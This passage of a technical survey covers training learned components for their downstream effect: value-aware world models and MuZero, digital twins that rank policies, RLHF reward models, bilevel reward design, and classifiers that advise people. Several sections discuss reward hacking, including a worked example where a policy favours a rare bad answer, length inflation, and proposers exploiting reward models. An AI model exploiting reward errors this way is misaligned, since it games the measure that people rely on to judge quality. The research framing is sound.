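| Planner's choice | Straight on | Straight on |
| Best choice under these estimates | Straight on | Left |

At first, the corridor and the ramp have the same value, so the model's mistake adds no loss. Then the robot discovers that the corridor is a shortcut, and the corridor's estimated value rises to 9. The model hasn't changed, but its loss jumps from 0 to 16. The planner still goes straight on and loses 3.

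More generally, if the model gives the corridor a probability *q* and the ramp 1 − *q*, the loss is

(1 − *q*)² × (*V*(corridor) − *V*(ramp))²

When the two values are equal, the loss is zero for every *q*, so its slope is zero too. Training on other junctions can then change *q* to any value, because the same network parameters make all the predictions. Maximum likelihood would keep moving *q* towards 1, because the recorded next state is the corridor regardless of its value.

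If the robot still has a record of turning left, it can retrain the model with the new estimates. But correcting the model also changes the values. The junction was worth 6 when the robot planned with the old model, and it is worth 9 with the corrected one. States that lead to the junction also become more valuable, which changes the loss for every transition into them. The model's training target therefore changes partly because the model itself has changed.

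Modhe and colleagues found this problem in two existing algorithms, SLBO and MBPO. Both update the world model many times before they update the value function, so after the first few model updates, the value estimates are based on an outdated model. When they swapped a value-aware loss into SLBO without other changes, the algorithm worked on easy tasks but usually failed to beat maximum likelihood on harder ones.

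The repair is to refit the value network during model training, after every 20 model updates in SLBO and every 5 in MBPO. The refitting uses imagined data from the current model, so it needs no new experience, and the policy stays the same. In SLBO, the repaired version earned more reward than the unrepaired one on every task except Pendulum and Acrobot, which are among the easiest. It also beat plain maximum likelihood on most tasks.

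The results with MBPO were weaker. Value-aware training with the repair came close to maximum likelihood on five tasks but didn't beat it, and it did very badly on two simulated running robots. The repair fixed a fault in value-aware losses but didn't make them generally better than training for accuracy.

### How MuZero learns

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes MuZero, the DeepMind system with the best-known world model trained to predict value. MuZero had to learn a model to plan with, whereas its predecessor, AlphaZero, used the actual rules of each game.

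MuZero has three networks. A representation network turns recent observations, such as a Go board or frames from an Atari game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A prediction network takes a hidden state, estimates its value, and assigns a probability to each possible move.

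To choose a move, MuZero runs a tree search. It encodes the current position, then uses the dynamics network to explore possible continuations, concentrating on moves that have led to high values so far or to which the prediction network assigns high probability. The share of the search that goes to each move defines an improved policy, from which MuZero picks its move.

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a past game and encodes only the first position. It feeds the next five recorded actions into the dynamics network one at a time and adds up three errors at each step:

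loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error)

The target for the reward is the reward the game gave, and the target for the policy is the improved policy from the search. In board games, the target for the value is the final result. In Atari games, it is the sum of the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after those. A small additional penalty keeps the parameters from growing too large.

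MuZero's loss trains the hidden state only to give the right rewards, values and move probabilities. The hidden state doesn't have to describe the next board or screen. After five imagined moves, it doesn't even have to match the hidden state that the representation network would produce from the real position five moves later. The loss still compares predictions with targets, so it is not regret, but the targets are the quantities that the search uses. Several of these targets change as MuZero improves, because they come from its own games and searches.

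MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's. The previous best system, R2D2, learned without a world model and had a median of 1,921%. A version of MuZero that reused old games more heavily reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames per game, compared with 431% for the best earlier system with the same amount of data.

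In Go, MuZero's learned model worked as well as AlphaZero's perfect one, even with up to 10 seconds of search per move, about 100 times as long as in training. In Atari, search helped much less, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulated continuations. MuZero played well there even when it picked moves directly from the prediction network.

### When the same action has several outcomes

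MuZero's dynamics network always gives the same next state for the same action. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that when a model instead samples from several possible next states, the usual value-aware losses can be lower for a wrong model than for the true one. They call these losses uncalibrated, meaning that minimising them doesn't always minimise the loss they stand in for. This is different from the calibration of stated probabilities.

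Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 half the time and a state worth 10 the other half, and never to a third state worth 4. The training loss is the squared difference between the value of one state sampled from the model and the value of one real outcome. The true model's sample is independent of the real outcome, so its squared error is 0 half the time and 100 the other half, for an average of 50. A model that always predicts the state worth 4 has an average squared error of 26. Training therefore favors this model, even though it predicts an average value of 4 when the true average is 5.

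The reason is that the sampled loss includes an extra term, the variance of the model's predicted values. Voelcker and colleagues remove this term by estimating the variance from several model samples and subtracting it.

MuZero's loss has another problem in this setting because it also trains the value function. If the model samples the state worth 0 when the real outcome was worth 10, the loss pulls the sampled state's value up towards 10. Over many examples, the values of both states move towards 5, even if the world model is perfect, and the planner can no longer tell the good outcome from the bad one. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the value function separately, with a standard method that compares each state's value with what followed that state.

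On small random problems, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except when outcomes were almost certain. On simulated robots, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved a humanoid's performance but made less difference to a dog's. The humanoid did best overall with a deterministic model and Farahmand's iterative loss. That loss was unstable in earlier studies but stable in these experiments, which suggests that older network designs were partly responsible for the instability.

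Voelcker and colleagues also proved that a deterministic model can be enough in a random environment, at least for predicting value one step ahead. If values change smoothly from state to state, some state between the two real outcomes is worth exactly 5, the expected value, and the model can always predict that state. The predicted value is then correct, even though the predicted state may never occur.

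### Unfamiliar policies and new goals

A model can predict values well for the policy that collected its data and badly for any other policy. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 MuZero agents on cartpole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. It compared the total reward that the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total that the real game gave.

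MuZero's learned model was very accurate over one or two steps, but its errors grew with the number of steps, even for MuZero's own policy. The errors were also larger for action sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In cartpole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training gave very inaccurate value estimates for the policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model assigns that policy the wrong value.

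He and colleagues then removed the move probabilities that guide the search and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, this search failed completely. In Cartpole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the real game. The move probabilities normally keep the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

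These results are consistent with MuZero's success in Go, where the search had both its move probabilities and its value network. But they suggest that the whole system can score well even when the world model alone supports little new planning. He and colleagues speculate that the model may mainly help the other networks represent values and policies.

*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the model and the policy on one shared objective, a lower bound on the real expected reward. A classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from the model's. The model learns to produce transitions that look real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the model's transitions don't.

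New goals cause the same problem as new policies. If the delivery robot's owner now wants it to collect parcels from the ramp, the ramp becomes more valuable than the corridor, and a model that confuses the two will send the robot the wrong way. Wei and colleagues count the ability to plan for different goals among the main attractions of a world model, but a model trained only on current values loses that ability. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that fitting a model too closely to one policy's data is often tolerable for a single fixed task but not when the environment changes.

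### Looking inside the hidden state

An engineer checking a plan needs to see what the model predicts, but MuZero's hidden states are only lists of numbers. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder network to turn these states back into board positions and game screens.

The decoded Go and Gomoku boards were accurate for positions like those from late in training. The Atari images had the right outlines but missed small moving objects, including the ball in Breakout. The pictures became blurrier as the dynamics network predicted further ahead. In the Atari games they got much worse after five steps, the furthest MuZero predicts in training.

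The decoder was trained together with MuZero, so its loss pushed the hidden states to keep visual information, and an ordinary MuZero's hidden states might contain less. The experiment suggests that keeping this information needn't hurt performance much. With the decoder, MuZero played slightly better at both board games. It scored 4,529 instead of 3,733 in Ms. Pacman and 359 instead of 383 in Breakout, and its Pong score hardly changed.

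Other systems train the world model mainly to reconstruct observations. Schrittwieser and colleagues objected that this uses most of the model's capacity on details that may not matter, such as a background pattern. But an image provides thousands of pixels to learn from, while a value is a single number that is often wrong early in training. He and colleagues suggest that the richer signal from images may help a model generalise when data is limited.

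The Dreamer systems, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, perform well with world models trained by reconstruction. DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, learns its policy from futures that its world model generates. With one set of settings it handled more than 150 tasks, and it was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Later in 2025, Dreamer 4 collected diamonds after learning only from recordings of the game. These results show that a world model can support good decisions even if it also learns irrelevant detail, but Dreamer and MuZero differ in too many ways for their scores to isolate the effect of the training loss.

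Many newer systems combine the two approaches. EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds a penalty when the predicted hidden state differs from the one encoded from the real next observation. In the robot's case, this would push the model to distinguish the corridor from the ramp even while their values were equal, as long as the encoder represented them differently. Voelcker and colleagues found a similar penalty necessary for any real progress on the humanoid tasks.

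### Digital twins that rank policies

A digital twin simulates a particular real system, such as a patient or a power plant, so that people can compare plans before trying one. Unlike MuZero's model, it has to produce simulations that a person can read. *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) trains twins both to predict what happens and to rank a set of candidate policies correctly.

A first theorem shows that if a family of twins can't represent the real system exactly, there is always some goal and some pair of policies that the most accurate twin ranks wrongly. For example, suppose a treatment works 60% of the time but the twin predicts 50%. If the alternative is a sure benefit worth 55% of a cure, the twin wrongly ranks the sure benefit above the treatment. The argument applies to any inexact twin, including one trained on rankings, so it doesn't show that ranking is the better objective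 for every set of policies. A second theorem shows that if the family contains a twin closer to the truth on the relevant transition than the most accurate twin is, there is a decision that the closer twin gets right and the most accurate one gets wrong.

One of their small simulations shows how this happens. The state changes by *a* − *a*³ after an action *a*, but the twin is restricted to a straight line through zero. Over the training range, from −1.5 to 1.5, the cubic term dominates, so the best-fitting line has a slope of about −0.35. The candidate actions are −0.58, 0 and 0.58, where the real relationship slopes upwards. The most accurate line therefore ranks them in reverse order, while DT² learns an upward slope that fits worse overall.

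In practice, nobody knows the true ranking when training the twin. DT² first estimates each policy's value from recorded data, using a method called fitted Q-evaluation that doesn't simulate anything. For each pair of policies, write Δ for the difference between these estimates and Δ̂ for the difference that the twin predicts. The ranking loss is

1 − average of tanh(Δ/α) × tanh(Δ̂/α)

where tanh is a smooth curve running from −1 to 1 and α sets how steep it is. A loss that only counted wrongly ordered pairs would have flat steps, like the SPO loss. With α = 1, a pair with Δ = 2 adds a loss of 0.07 if the twin also predicts 2, and 1.45 if it predicts −0.5. Pairs with nearly equal estimates hardly affect training.

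If the twin predicts a difference in the right direction, the ranking loss keeps falling as that predicted difference grows, even past its true size. The ranking loss alone therefore doesn't determine the size of the predicted values, much as regret didn't determine the scale of the road costs, so DT² also keeps the ordinary prediction loss. In the main experiments, the ranking loss had a weight of 0.1 and the prediction loss 0.9.

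Amad and van der Schaar tested DT² on six simulated control tasks with five kinds of network. Average regret when choosing among six policies fell from 4.08 to 1.88, while the average squared prediction error rose from 1.21 to 1.41. The tasks have different reward scales, so the average regret depends heavily on a few tasks. The next table gives the regret for each task, using the best kind of network for each twin.

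| Task | Twin trained for accuracy | Fitted Q-evaluation alone | DT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Lunar Lander | 1.41 | 2.51 | 0.45 |
| Hopper | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Walker | 0.55 | 1.18 | 0.21 |
| Cheetah | 2.77 | 1.29 | 0.55 |
| Ant | 7.10 | 0 | 1.64 |

DT² had lower regret than fitted Q-evaluation, the source of its rankings, on three of the six tasks. On all six, it produced simulations that a person could inspect, which fitted Q-evaluation can't do. An older value-aware method, which weights prediction errors by how strongly they affect the estimated values, had higher regret than the accuracy-trained twin on all six tasks. Amad and van der Schaar had to adapt that method from a setting where the learner can keep collecting data, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

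They also tested DT² on a simulated cancer patient with five treatment plans, ranging from no treatment to aggressive combined therapy. Regret fell from 59.6 to 27.0, while prediction error rose by only about 2%. For 11 policies not used in training, regret fell from 95.9 to 49.3, each with an uncertainty of about 18. So the twin had learned something useful beyond ranking the original five plans, at least for the same measure of success.

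The control tests were favourable to DT² in one respect, because the researchers collected the training data by running the candidate policies. Hospital records, by contrast, may contain few patients who received anything like a proposed treatment. In that case, fitted Q-evaluation can rank the treatments wrongly, and DT² would then train the twin to produce convincing simulations that support the wrong choice.

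## Reward models judged by the policies they produce

The games and simulated robots in the previous section had rewards that a program could compute. Nobody can write a formula for how helpful an answer is, so engineers who train language models usually fit a second network, called a reward model, to people's judgements. Here the reward model is the component, and its scores determine what the language model learns.

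### From comparisons to a trained policy

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer:

P(first preferred) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

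Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the chosen answer scores one point more than the other, its probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point less, the loss is 1.31. Only the difference counts, so adding five points to both scores changes nothing.

The language model, which is the policy, then generates answers to new prompts. Training makes answers that score above the policy's average more likely and the others less likely. The objective is

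average score − λ × (divergence from the initial policy)

where the divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and λ sets the penalty for moving.

A reward model's accuracy is the share of compared pairs that it ranks as people do, while the downstream result is the quality of the trained policy's answers. The two can differ because training moves the policy towards the answers that score highest, even if such answers were rare in the comparisons. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026), the policy that maximises the objective multiplies each answer's initial probability by exp(*r*/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

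Suppose a reward model ranks ordinary answers correctly, with scores close to 0, but gives a score of 1 to a bad kind of answer that the initial policy produces once in 1,000 attempts. It still ranks at least 99.8% of pairs from the initial policy correctly. With λ = 0.1, however, the best policy under these scores gives the bad answer about 96% of the time, which researchers call reward hacking. With λ = 0.2, it gives the bad answer 13% of the time.

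### A perfect ranking can teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every pair correctly and still barely improve the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why. Take a simple policy with one adjustable number for each answer, where a higher number makes the answer more likely. Ignoring the divergence penalty, the slope of the average score with respect to an answer's number is

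probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

If the policy gives two answers equally often and the better one scores one point more, the slope is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. If the better answer scores only 0.1 more, the slope is 0.025. The ranking is the same in both cases, but training starts at a tenth of the speed in the second.

Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance *v*, the variance of the scores over the policy's current answers. They prove that when *v* is low, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to *v*^(−1/3). This holds for both the true reward and the reward model's scores. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this lower bound tenfold.

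Multiplying every score by ten raises the variance, so reward models can be compared fairly only when their scores are on the same scale. Even then, a reward model can have low variance if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy often produces and separates only the rare ones. Razin and colleagues prove that, for simple policies, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. The inaccurate model works because it scores one good answer much higher than all the others.

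They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. To measure the true reward cheaply, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, instead of human judges. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They also made a sixth by compressing the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. The table shows four of the six, along with the true reward.

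| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted to an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted to the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one fitted reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from fitted reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse because of reward hacking. Accuracy therefore still matters, especially in long training runs.

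After one pass, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful.

Reward variance also depends on the policy, because each policy gives different answers. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between them. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

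### Wrong scores that help

Some scoring errors can speed up training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give the case of a mediocre answer that the policy already produces often. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 20%, and bad answers worth −1 make up the rest. The average is −0.62, and the slope formula gives:

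| Score for the mediocre answer | Slope for the best answer | Slope for the mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.016 | 0.284 |
| −1 (wrong) | 0.020 | −0.004 |

With correct scores, training initially favours the mediocre answer far more strongly than the best one. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the average score is close to 0.8 and the best answer has little advantage over it. Shang and colleagues prove that the policy can stay in this state arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer at −1 avoids the delay.

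They also show that some errors have little effect, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never gives. That result covers a limited amount of training, whereas the earlier example, in which a rare bad answer took over, describes the policy that training would eventually reach.

The same problem arises when engineers decide whether to give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions in the same response. One such instruction was to start with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and another gave one point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start of training, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work.

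An accuracy score that ignores harmless errors should therefore predict training results better. Shang and colleagues built one that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four language models, it usually predicted how much training improved the language model better than ordinary accuracy did. Its correlation with that improvement was still below 0.4, and in some settings the correlations were negative.

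### What benchmark scores predict

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which ask the reward model to pick the correct answer from four. It also tested how well scores on the benchmark predicted a reward model's performance in two uses.

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one to show. Across 113 reward models choosing among 16 answers, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. A strong correlation makes sense because the method uses only the reward model's ranking of the answers. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N sampling.

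Training a policy gave a different result. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks beforehand. Very low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results. But reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, with task averages close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on the same preference data.

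Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this. They had started from a different model than the policy had, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, even though that model and Tulu 3 share a base model. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from the policy's. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

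Differences can also appear late in training. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks by using each to train a copy of the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on other tests while the other's performance collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found a likely cause of such failures. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores mainly by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

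### Training the reward on its results

If accuracy predicts the result so poorly, engineers can train the reward on the result itself. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, describe this as a problem with two levels. The inner level trains a policy on a reward with parameters *x*. The outer level adjusts *x* to reduce a loss *f* that measures how the trained policy performs:

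minimise *f*(*x*, π\*(*x*)), where π\*(*x*) is the best policy under the reward with parameters *x*

The outer loss has to come from a trusted measure of quality. If it came from the learned reward, training could reach a perfect score by giving every action the maximum reward. Yang and colleagues' reward-shaping example therefore keeps the original task reward at the outer level, while the policy trains on an altered reward that is easier to learn from.

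For language models, the trusted measure can be a set of human comparisons. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) trains a policy on the reward model's scores, then compares the probabilities the policy gives to the answer people preferred and the one they rejected. The reward model's loss is low only if the policy trained on it favours the preferred answers. Jia trained one reward model across several kinds of text, used it to train policies for 22 other kinds, and got better results than the standard methods.

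Other two-level versions of RLHF change less. In the version that Yang and colleagues describe, the outer loss still measures how accurately the reward model predicts human choices, but the answers come from the policy trained with that reward model. This keeps the comparisons relevant as the policy changes, but people must keep judging new answers.

### The gradient through the inner level

To improve the reward, the outer level needs to know how the trained policy would change if the reward changed slightly. Write *J* for the total reward that the inner level maximises. The chain rule gives

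d*f*/d*x* = ∂*f*/∂*x* − (∂²*J*/∂*x*∂π) (∂²*J*/∂π²)⁻¹ (∂*f*/∂π)

The inverse in the middle causes most of the trouble. Suppose the policy has a single parameter θ and *J* = *x*θ − *k*θ²/2, where *k* measures how sharply *J* curves around its peak. The best θ is *x*/*k*, so raising *x* by 0.01 moves it by 0.01 when *k* is 1, but by 1 when *k* is 0.01. When the inner objective is nearly flat, a tiny change in the reward can produce a very different policy, and the gradient becomes very large.

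The calculation also takes a lot of compute. The matrix ∂²*J*/∂π² has a row and a column for every policy parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries. Jia avoids inverting it by differentiating through each step of the inner training. The resulting gradient contains a product with one factor for every later step, so it can grow or shrink quickly as the inner training gets longer.

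*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) avoids second derivatives by training two policies side by side. One maximises only the learned reward, while the other also tries to reduce the outer loss. The method raises the reward for behaviour more common in the second policy and lowers it for behaviour more common in the first. It updates both policies and the reward together, so the inner training doesn't have to finish before each change to the reward.

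Zeng and colleagues also add a bonus for choosing actions more randomly. Without it, the best policy can jump from one action to another as the reward changes, which produces the same flat steps as the SPO loss in route planning. The bonus smooths these jumps but changes the problem, so they gradually reduce it to zero. Under their guarantee, halving the bound on the squared gradient then takes about 1,000 times as many samples, compared with 8 times if the bonus stays fixed. The method may still settle on a reward that is not the best one.

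An exact gradient doesn't remove this risk. In one test in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026), a penalty of 30 for one part of the environment made the exact gradients explode, and the method using them got stuck at a poor solution. Reducing the penalty to 20 or 10 eased the problem. A method that estimated the gradient more smoothly worked with all three penalties.

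When RLHF includes a divergence penalty, the earlier exponential formula gives the best policy for any set of scores. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* uses this to rewrite the two levels as one and train the policy directly on comparisons, without training a separate reward model.

### A language model that writes rewards

Engineers can also treat the whole inner training run as a black box, which avoids computing a gradient through it. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DERL, which trains a small language model, the proposer, to write reward formulas. At each step the proposer writes several formulas, and each one trains a separate policy. The policies' success on validation tasks is the proposer's reward, so it learns to write more formulas like the ones that worked.

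For tasks with many actions, the formulas combine four numbers. One, *g*₁, records whether the policy completed the task. The others, *g*₂ to *g*₄, are the average scores that a rule-based check gives the steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One possible formula is

*g*₁ + *g*₂ × *g*₃/2 − *g*₄/3

A successful attempt with step scores of 0.5, 1 and 0 in the three parts earns 1.25.

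Cheng and colleagues tested DERL on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science tasks. The table gives success rates for policies with 1.5 billion parameters. DERL-base finds one formula for all of training. DERL-full finds a new formula for each stage, and each stage starts from the best policy of the previous one.

| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new task types | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new task types |
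|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 76.6% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Average of the four numbers | 88.1% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| RLVMR, designed by hand | 89.1% | 56.3% | 46.9% | 26.5% |
| DERL-base | 91.0% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| DERL-full | 91.8% | 76.4% | 98.2% | 31.3% |

On familiar ALFWorld tasks, most of the improvement over rewarding success alone came from using step scores at all, since a plain average reached 88.1%. The learned formulas mattered more on new types of task. In ScienceWorld, however, DERL-full's large gain on familiar tasks barely carried over to new ones.

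In mathematics, DERL improved only slightly on a reward for correct answers alone. A policy trained with that reward solved 59.1% of problems on the MATH benchmark, while the two versions of DERL reached 60.5% and 60.9%. Averaging extra checks, such as the format of the answer, into the reward lowered the score to 54.9%, but DERL learned to avoid this harm. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes a similar result from 2020, in which a two-level method learned to ignore misleading hints in a reward.

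The final policies had no more training than those in the comparison, but the search for their reward formulas took additional training. On ALFWorld, DERL-base took 16 outer steps, and each candidate formula needed a 40-epoch training run. If each step tries eight formulas, the search takes 5,120 epochs to find a reward for one final run of 100. DERL-full needs less training, about one full run for each formula tried in a step. Cheng and colleagues also found that the trained proposer beat random search and an untrained language model with the same compute, so the gain did not come just from trying many formulas.

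DERL's outer measure is unusually reliable because a program can check whether a task is complete or an answer is right. Cheng and colleagues also keep the validation tasks separate from the final tests. If the measure were another reward model, the proposer could learn to write rewards that exploit its mistakes.

### The best reward for a limited learner

The idea that a learner may need a different reward from the designer's own is older than RLHF. From 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg studied the "optimal reward problem". *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) summarises this as finding the reward that leads an agent to do best on the designer's reward. Sorg and colleagues showed that the best reward to give the agent can differ from the designer's, even when the designer knows their own reward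 exactly, because the agent is limited.

An agent that could plan perfectly would need only the designer's reward, but an agent with limited foresight may need a different one. Suppose a delivery robot looks just one move ahead. It can leave a parcel in a nearby locker, which is worth 1 to the designer, or enter a corridor and then deliver the parcel to the customer's door, which is worth 5. Entering the corridor earns nothing by itself, so the robot uses the locker. If the designer adds a bonus of 2 for entering the corridor, the robot goes in. Delivery to the door is then one move away, so the robot completes it.

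A robot with the same rewards that looks 100 moves ahead and replans after every move keeps putting off the delivery. Stepping in and out of the corridor earns about 100 over that period, while going straight to the door earns 7.

| Robot | Value to the designer, original reward | Value to the designer, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one move ahead | 1 | 5 |
| Looks 100 moves ahead | 5 | 0 |

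The designer can fix this by taking back the 2 points whenever the robot leaves the corridor, in either direction. Both robots then deliver to the door. This is an example of potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing which policy is best. It can still make learning worse. According to the 2026 review, *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) found settings where it substantially reduced performance.

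### When the learner changes

The right reward can change even while a single learner is training. In an example from *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the designer recalculates the reward after each update to the policy. The first reward gives the worst action the lowest possible score and every other action the highest. Once the learner has dropped the worst action, the next reward also gives the second-worst action the lowest score, even though the designer's opinion of that action hasn't changed.

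DERL-full's formulas have a similar dependence. Each one suits a policy that has already trained on the earlier formulas, and Cheng and colleagues reuse them in the same order. DERL's formulas can also include terms that nobody would state as a preference. For example, the formula above subtracts points for good steps near the end of a task. If such a formula worked well, that would show that it helped this policy learn, without implying that people prefer careless endings.

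Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that even a hand-written reward is only evidence of what its designer wants, and that its meaning depends on the situations the designer had in mind. The meaning of a reward found by a two-level search also depends on the learner. Someone who sees the corridor bonus without knowing about the short-sighted robot could conclude that the designer values walking into corridors.

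A reward model fitted to comparisons has limits too. Razin and colleagues show that its usefulness depends on the policy, and its scores can be wrong for answers unlike those that people compared. If engineers retrain it on the policy's answers, the policy also influences its future scores, which can lead to what *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) calls alignment collapse. But its scores still have a meaning that doesn't depend on any particular learner, because they predict which of two answers people will prefer. Engineers can check that prediction by asking people to compare more answers.

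The case for two-level training is therefore strongest when a reliable test of success is easy to run but gives too little guidance during learning, as in ALFWorld. It is weaker when the only trusted measure is human judgement, because each change to the reward may require new comparisons. Either way, engineers can keep the trusted measure separate from the reward they use for training. If they switch to a different language model, they may need to find a new reward, but they can still judge the new policy by the same measure.

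## Classifiers that advise human decision makers

Doctors, loan officers and judges often use a classifier's output as advice, which they can ignore. The advice is usually a predicted label, such as "malignant", and a confidence, which is the stated probability that the label is correct. Two people who receive the same advice may disagree about which mistakes are worse.

Engineers can train the classifier on the result that the person and the classifier achieve together, which requires a model of how the person uses advice. Or they can make the classifier's probabilities reliable enough that people who weigh errors differently can each make good decisions from them.

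### Training for the team's result

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, took the first approach. In their model, a person either accepts the classifier's label or solves the task alone. A correct decision earns 1, a mistake costs β, and solving the task costs an extra λ in time and effort. The person solves tasks correctly with probability *a*, trusts the stated confidence and picks the option with the higher expected value. The person therefore accepts the label when

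confidence ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β)

For a person who never makes mistakes (*a* = 1), with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. Write *h*(*y*) for the probability that the classifier gives to the true label *y*. The team's expected utility on one case is

(1 + β)·*h*(*y*) − β if the person accepts

(1 + β)·*a* − β − λ if the person solves the task

The second line doesn't depend on the classifier, so accuracy on those cases doesn't help. A classifier too simple to be right everywhere can trade accuracy on them for accuracy on the cases where the person will accept its advice. The second line is also flat, like the SPO loss, so it gives no gradient. Bansal and colleagues therefore started from a classifier already trained for accuracy.

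The experiments used simulated people and six datasets. Two were artificial, Scenario1 and Moons, and four were real, covering credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The table shows how training a linear classifier on expected utility changed its results. Realised utility counts the rewards and penalties for the decisions the team would actually have made.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Change in accuracy | Change in expected utility | Change in realised utility |
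|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 | 85.8% | −16.5 points | +0.102 | +0.061 |
| Moons | 88.5% | −2.0 points | +0.079 | −0.006 |
| FICO credit risk | 72.9% | −24.7 points | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| German credit | 75.4% | −1.5 points | 0 | −0.019 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% | −17.0 points | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| Hospital deaths | 88.1% | −0.4 points | +0.066 | −0.035 |

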